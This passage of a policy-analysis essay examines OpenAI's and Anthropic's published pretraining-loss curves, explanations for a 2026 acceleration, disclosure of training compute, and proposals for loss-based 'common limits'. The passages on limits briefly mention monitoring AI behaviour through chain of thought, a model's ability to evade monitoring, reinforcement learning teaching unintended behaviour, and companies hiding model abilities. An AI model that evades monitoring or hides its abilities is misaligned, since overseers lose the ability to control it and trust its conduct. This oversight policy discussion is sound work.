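Reinforcement learning is the most likely main cause of o3's lead over GPT-4o, but pretraining loss can't be used to separate its effect from that of the longer answers it makes possible. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering, and its lead would be smaller if both models had the same token budget. A gain from reinforcement learning also isn't necessarily a gain from better methods, because OpenAI may have spent far more compute on that stage for o3 than for o1. That would be a form of scaling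 that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Pretraining still mattered, since a fall of 0.028 in loss went with a gain of ten points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Neither model reasons at length, so the comparison leaves out most of the effect of reasoning. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan thinks that a model with a low loss should usually be at least fairly capable after ordinary post-training, and that heavy reinforcement learning can take it much further. Kaplan therefore objects to Pachocki's proposal that companies use loss to help pace development, because a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

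The number of index points gained per unit of loss varies too much for an analyst to convert a fall in loss into points and attribute the rest of a gain to post-training. At the rate observed from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. The actual gain was 27, even though OpenAI presumably didn't reduce its post-training in between. The rate also varies among Anthropic's models. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss 0.002 lower, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points with a loss 0.011 lower than Fable 5.1's.

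The timing of the speed-ups supports the same view. nostalgebraist found that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while the company's pretraining loss hardly changed. The loss didn't begin to fall quickly until more than a year later, so better pretraining did not cause the 2024 speed-up.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

More compute is the simplest explanation for the break in 2026, and OpenAI certainly had more. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total computing power grew 4.5-fold during 2025. If OpenAI kept its pretraining runs small while its capacity grew, it could then have scaled them up suddenly.

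However, compute alone would have had to grow implausibly fast. Suppose GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, and its 0.028 improvement came entirely from that increase. The further fall of 0.115 to GPT-6.2 Astra would then require about four more tenfold increases, or more if returns diminish. GPT-4.5 may be a poor guide, since the regression by Mertens and colleagues suggested that it used its compute inefficiently. But even if each tenfold increase produced twice the improvement, OpenAI would have needed a run more than 100 times as large as GPT-4.5's within two years.

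gw proposes a broader explanation, that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining and applied two years of stored-up research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud in roughly those terms. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's line. gw puts five to six months between Spud and the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up more than once, perhaps with overlapping runs, using compute it had not previously devoted to pretraining. gw calls this the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

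OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas. A launch announcement is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what gw had pieced together from other sources.

AI-assisted research is the explanation with the largest consequences, because it could sustain the faster pace. METR had already judged that AI assistance accounted for most of the speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026. It explains the start of OpenAI's break less well. If a large run takes three to four months, OpenAI began the run for a March model around November or December 2025, when coding agents had only just become widely useful, and researchers would have settled most of the design before that. AI assistance could have contributed much more to the models that OpenAI pretrained in mid-2026.

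Pachocki's forecast also suggests that AI's main effect on pretraining is still to come. Lorica reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI's help. If AI had already produced most of the fall in loss, he would have had little reason to describe the burst as a future possibility.

If stored-up research and unused compute are the main cause, the fall in loss should slow within a year or so as they run out. If AI assistance is the main cause, loss should keep falling quickly. The internal model from November has a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about ten weeks of progress at the new pace, so OpenAI had not yet run out of improvements.

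### Whether the break is an artefact

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small.

Every model gets the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses, and its effect mostly cancels when one model is compared with another. Even with a small sample, random error is therefore unlikely to explain a fall in loss of more than 0.1 over several successive models.

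Systematic error is a more serious concern. If the sample contains code that relies on recent software libraries, newer models have an advantage because their training data covers those libraries. Training on more code also lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily improving it at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. OpenAI could check both possibilities by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

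A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also distort comparisons of published losses. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text contains. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file sum to 900. If the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If the new one splits it into 950, the loss is about 0.95, even though the model predicts the file equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its switch of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

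An uncorrected tokenizer switch in 2024 can't explain a break in 2026, but it could make the break look larger. If the new tokenizer produced 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.859 in the old units. The record would then omit an improvement of 0.045, as much as two years of progress at the old pace. Progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, and the ratio of seven would be too high.

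Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, on different text, which is some evidence that the change isn't purely an artefact. The evidence isn't strong, because the change is much less clear for Anthropic and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that each company tests on its own code. If both companies had added more code to their training data, both losses would have fallen faster.

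The break most likely began because OpenAI applied accumulated research to larger runs. AI assistance may explain a growing part of the fall since then. The tokenizer and the choice of test text could explain some of the sevenfold ratio, but probably not the break.

### Why the capability indices did not break trend

If OpenAI's pretrained models suddenly began to improve several times faster, we would expect their benchmark scores to rise faster too. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, has a break at that time. In a research note of December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason for the lack of a break.

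They propose that models differ in how well the pretrained model predicts the next token, which loss measures, and in how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens, for example by working through a problem in steps, checking the result and starting again. Using tokens more effectively can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so each index reflects a combination of the two abilities.

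Suppose a company's index score rises by 13 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, better use of tokens adds 11 points and better pretraining adds 2. In 2026, better use of tokens adds 4 and better pretraining adds 9. The index rises at the same rate in both years, but training loss falls several times faster in 2026.

The hypothesis fits the early part of OpenAI's record well, since o1 and o3 gained many points with almost no change in loss. It explains 2026 less well, because progress from reinforcement learning would have to slow just as progress from pretraining sped up. That would be quite a coincidence if the two were independent, but they compete for the same researchers and chips, so a company could produce this pattern by moving both from reinforcement learning back to pretraining.

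Something besides loss must have raised the index scores in 2024 and 2025, because two nearly equal losses correspond to scores 22 points apart. Loss and the indices have different scales, which could make a straight line on one appear bent on the other, but this difference can't explain a gap that large between nearly equal losses.

A tester could check METR's hypothesis by making models answer immediately, without any reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that restriction should rise slowly until early 2026 and much faster afterwards. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found its models could do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss fell, which gives the hypothesis some support. The hypothesis comes from a METR note, which gets less review than METR's research reports and doesn't necessarily represent the views of the whole organisation.

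### What loss leaves unknown without compute

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute in place of dates. That version would show how much of the fall in loss came from scale. The current chart can't show this, because a company can reach the same loss by doubling its compute or by making its methods twice as efficient.

Even when methods stay the same, the scaling law leaves wide uncertainty about the increase in compute. The table gives the increase needed to lower the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-4.5's 0.876, using the earlier illustrative value of 0.05 for α and three values for E.

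| Loss that no compute can remove (E) | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3-fold |
| 0.6 | 7-fold |
| 0.7 | 19-fold |

The record narrows the range for E a little, because the internal model reached 0.732 and E must be lower, but all three rows remain possible. If OpenAI's methods also became three times as efficient between the two models, the increases shrink to about 1-fold, 2-fold and 6-fold, and in the first case scaling contributed almost nothing.

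Differences in efficiency can be much larger than that. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a small AI developer, reports matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic used about half as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3, at a cost of about $0.5 million. Anyone who inferred Magic's compute from its model's performance, using DeepSeek as the reference, would have overestimated it about 50-fold.

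Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, which gives outsiders an upper limit on their compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in capability, so loss is now a much better guide to a model's strength than training compute. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. This suggests that scale contributed less to Anthropic's recent gains than outsiders had assumed. Outsiders still can't calculate how much scale contributed, because they would need the compute used for both the older and the newer model, and for most models they have only an upper limit.

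Loss doesn't determine the number of parameters either, since a smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one.

Outsiders also cannot rank the two companies by their losses. Anthropic's best value is 0.225 and OpenAI's is 0.732, but each company uses its own text and units. Any model has a lower loss on predictable code than on unusual code. The difference in units alone could account for the entire gap. If OpenAI averaged over tokens, Anthropic averaged over characters, and a token contained 3.25 characters, the two values would describe equally good predictions.

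Faisal and oaoage both report that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even the shapes need careful comparison, because changing the units also rescales the slopes. OpenAI's slope of 0.156 a year therefore can't be called faster than Anthropic's 0.043. The ratio of a company's later slope to its earlier one doesn't depend on the units, but it still depends on the text.

Training details can also shift a single loss value. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, toward the end of pretraining. 机器之心 reports Kaplan saying that a different schedule, or test text in an unfamiliar format, can make the loss look worse without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. A small difference between two models from the same company may therefore reflect such a choice rather than a difference in strength. This could explain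 the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3, but the fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is probably too large to explain this way.

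## What to ask developers to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves without disclosing the training compute. With a few more figures, outsiders could work out how much of the improvement came from scaling.

### Which figure answers which question

| Disclosure | Question it would answer | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately | How much did the company scale up each stage? | How many points the extra compute was worth |
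| Total and active parameters | How much compute does each token of an answer take, and how accurate are outside estimates of size? | How well the company trained the model |
| Loss on a shared test set | Which company's pretrained model predicts text better? | Whether compute or better methods lowered the loss |
| Scores at fixed inference compute | How much of a model's lead comes from longer answers? | What caused the rest of the lead |
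| A series of models trained by one recipe at several sizes | How many points does a tenfold increase in compute add? | Whether the trend continues up to the largest models |

Suppose the developer of Alder and Birch, the invented models 20 points apart, discloses that Birch took ten times as much pretraining compute as Alder. Suppose it also publishes results for a series of smaller models trained by Alder's recipe, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points. Readers can then combine the two figures and attribute 8 of the 20 points to scaling.

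Next, the company trains a model by Birch's recipe with only Alder's compute. Its loss matches that of a model trained by Alder's recipe with 3.2 times as much compute, so better pretraining methods account for another 4 points. When testers give Alder and Birch the same inference compute, the gap between them shrinks by 3 points. The remaining 5 points come from post-training. An outsider who had only the loss figures and the series could work out that pretraining contributed 12 points, but not how much of that came from scale and how much from methods.

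Davidson asks companies to publish this kind of comparison between recipes as a way to judge whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson also thinks companies probably already measure their algorithmic progress every few months. If so, publishing it would take little extra work.

After OpenAI's publication, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discussed what additional data would help to interpret it. Judging from the explanations still in dispute, the most useful additions would be the pretraining compute of each of the 13 models, the same curve measured on ordinary prose, and the date each training run finished. The compute figures would test whether OpenAI had simply scaled up, and the prose curve would test whether the bend appears only in code. The finishing dates matter because METR plotted the models by release date, which a company can move.

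### What the law requires, and who sees it

The European Union's AI Act requires the most disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the parameter count, training time and training compute. The EU's AI Office and national regulators can request it. Businesses that build products on the model should also receive the parameter count, although the developer can invoke trade secrets. Open-weight models are mostly exempt from both duties.

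The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Under its July 2025 guidelines, compute estimates should be accurate to within 30 percent. The AI Office can therefore obtain a far more accurate figure than outsiders have, since Epoch AI's least certain estimates have an error margin of a factor of 31 in either direction.

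The public sees almost none of this, because the Act obliges regulators to protect trade secrets. Developers do have to publish a summary of their training data, but the official template asks for the amount of text only in broad bands, the highest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Readers could infer that a listed model had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but outsiders already believed that about GPT-4.

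California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these documents has to give the model's compute or parameter count.

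The California threshold may already exclude many frontier models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, and 机器之心 reports that many were far below. The law would not require a release report for those models, however capable they were. A compute threshold works only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability, and better methods keep increasing how much it produces.

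New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has the same compute threshold and similar publication duties. It also sets up a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. It doesn't require developers to publish training compute or model size either.

The main federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as an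 instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". An audit under the accord could examine compute figures, but these articles don't mention any requirement to publish them.

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, measures what companies disclose publicly. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. A middling overall score is weak evidence of how much a company discloses about compute and model size, since Anthropic got no points for compute.

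### Common limits based on loss

The newest proposals come from the companies. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly to argue for what he calls common limits, under which developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought.

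*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage from the proposal that suggests where a limit might fall. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. The company's best internal model reached 0.732 in November 2026. At the pace METR measured for that year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, which leaves little time to agree on a limit.

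Davidmanheim objects that the companies' losses aren't comparable, because Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word. Suppose a test file has 4,000 characters. One company splits it into 1,000 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 1,600 tokens and gets 0.50. Both models have a total loss of 800, so they predict the file equally well. But if a rule barred average losses below 0.70 per token, the second company would already have broken it, while the first could still lower its loss further.

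If both companies use the same text, dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models 0.20 and removes the problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). The third party would have to keep the text out of every company's training data. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase argues that companies should publish even before such a set exists, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most at first.

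Kaplan welcomes the publication but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. One is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Another is that a company could evade the limit at almost no cost by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply.

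Kaplan also expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about gaming. In their extreme example, a company builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. An auditor would quickly notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, someone would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be unclear. For instance, a company might have good reasons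 to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which would make the standard loss a poor measure of them.

They also worry that companies would keep improving their methods while the limit held. Those unused improvements could leak to a competitor, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit was lifted. If methods had become ten times as efficient by then, the company's next training run would benefit as much as it would from a tenfold increase in compute, without any new chips. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised the same problem.

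Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, because a delay is worth having even if companies later make up part of it, and a standard can be amended once it exists. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted improvements in pretraining methods and if an independent body judged compliance. That body would need the comparisons between recipes that Davidson asks for, since it couldn't tell from a company's loss alone whether the company's methods had improved.

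Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. If developers published both loss and capability after training, the public could repeat the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 for every new model. Kaplan's list leaves out training compute, which makes sense if the goal is to set a limit, because a regulator can judge how strong a model is without knowing how the company made it so strong. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers loss a better basis for a limit than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But someone measuring the gain from scaling does need to know how the company made the model stronger, including how much training compute it used.

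### Publishing how a company divides its compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company publish, perhaps every two weeks, the share of its compute that goes to each use. In one of their hypothetical disclosures, 64 percent goes to research to make models more capable, 21 percent to serving customers, and the rest to safety filters, other research and idle chips. The company would log every job, recording its chip type and hours used, and an outside auditor would verify the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if the company tried to cheat.

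The 64 percent figure is too coarse for measuring scaling because it combines final training runs with experiments and the generation of training data. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. But a company that kept such a log could easily report its final pretraining and reinforcement learning runs separately. An analyst would then need only the chips' utilisation to convert the hours into FLOP.

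Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later move it to financial reports or another channel where misreporting carries real liability.

### Whether disclosure helps competitors

Developers reasonably object that these figures would help their rivals. Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that social and legal barriers make it very hard for companies to share details privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. Cotra considers this a benefit for safety, but rivals would study a published scaling curve just as closely.

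How much disclosure harms a company depends on what it discloses. A detailed description of a training recipe could save a competitor months of experiments. Knowing the total training compute of a model that has been on sale for a year would help much less, because the competitor would still have to work out how to use that compute well. Companies could limit the harm in several ways, but some of these would leave the public with very little to check.

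| Arrangement | What the public could verify |
|---|---|
| Confidential reporting to a regulator | That the company has filed its figures and, if the regulator says so, which side of a threshold a model is on |
| Outside auditors | That an independent party checked the company's claims, and how, but not the withheld figures |
| Delayed release | How much scale and methods each contributed, but only for older models |
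| Indexed values | How much scale and methods each contributed at one company, if someone trustworthy has checked the raw figures |

The EU currently has confidential reporting, which helps the AI Office but does not help researchers outside it explain gains in capability.

Auditors can investigate in more depth. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation requiring audits and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has already begun working with some embedded evaluators. But if an evaluator publishes only a conclusion, readers can't tell whether the investigation was any good. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell the competent ones from those who are too friendly to the company.

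Delaying disclosure weakens the competitive objection considerably. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that methods improve about sixfold a year. At that rate, a two-year-old recipe needs about 36 times as much compute as a current one to reach the same capability, so few competitors would want to copy it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it is hard to see what a rival could still gain from knowing its training compute. But two-year-old figures can't show whether progress is speeding up now.

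Companies could disclose indexed training compute immediately, by setting one model's compute at 1 and reporting the others as multiples of it. Suppose OpenAI gave GPT-4 a value of 1 and GPT-4.5 a value of 10. With the average slope from Ho and colleagues, scaling would account for 0.39 of the 0.49 units between the two models, or about 80 percent, and nobody would need to know the FLOP for either. But if the true figure for one model leaked, anyone could calculate all the others. Indexed values also can't support a common limit on loss, which would need the same scale for every company.

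The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly, would require the most disclosure. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that more or less everything an AI researcher could see, including training code and scaling curves, would be open to everyone. That would answer every question in this field, but it depends on governments first removing the reason to compete.

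A more modest request would combine three of the arrangements. At each release, the developer would publish indexed compute for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, and an auditor would confirm the raw figures behind the index. The developer would release those figures two years later, so that readers could check both the index and the auditor's confirmation.
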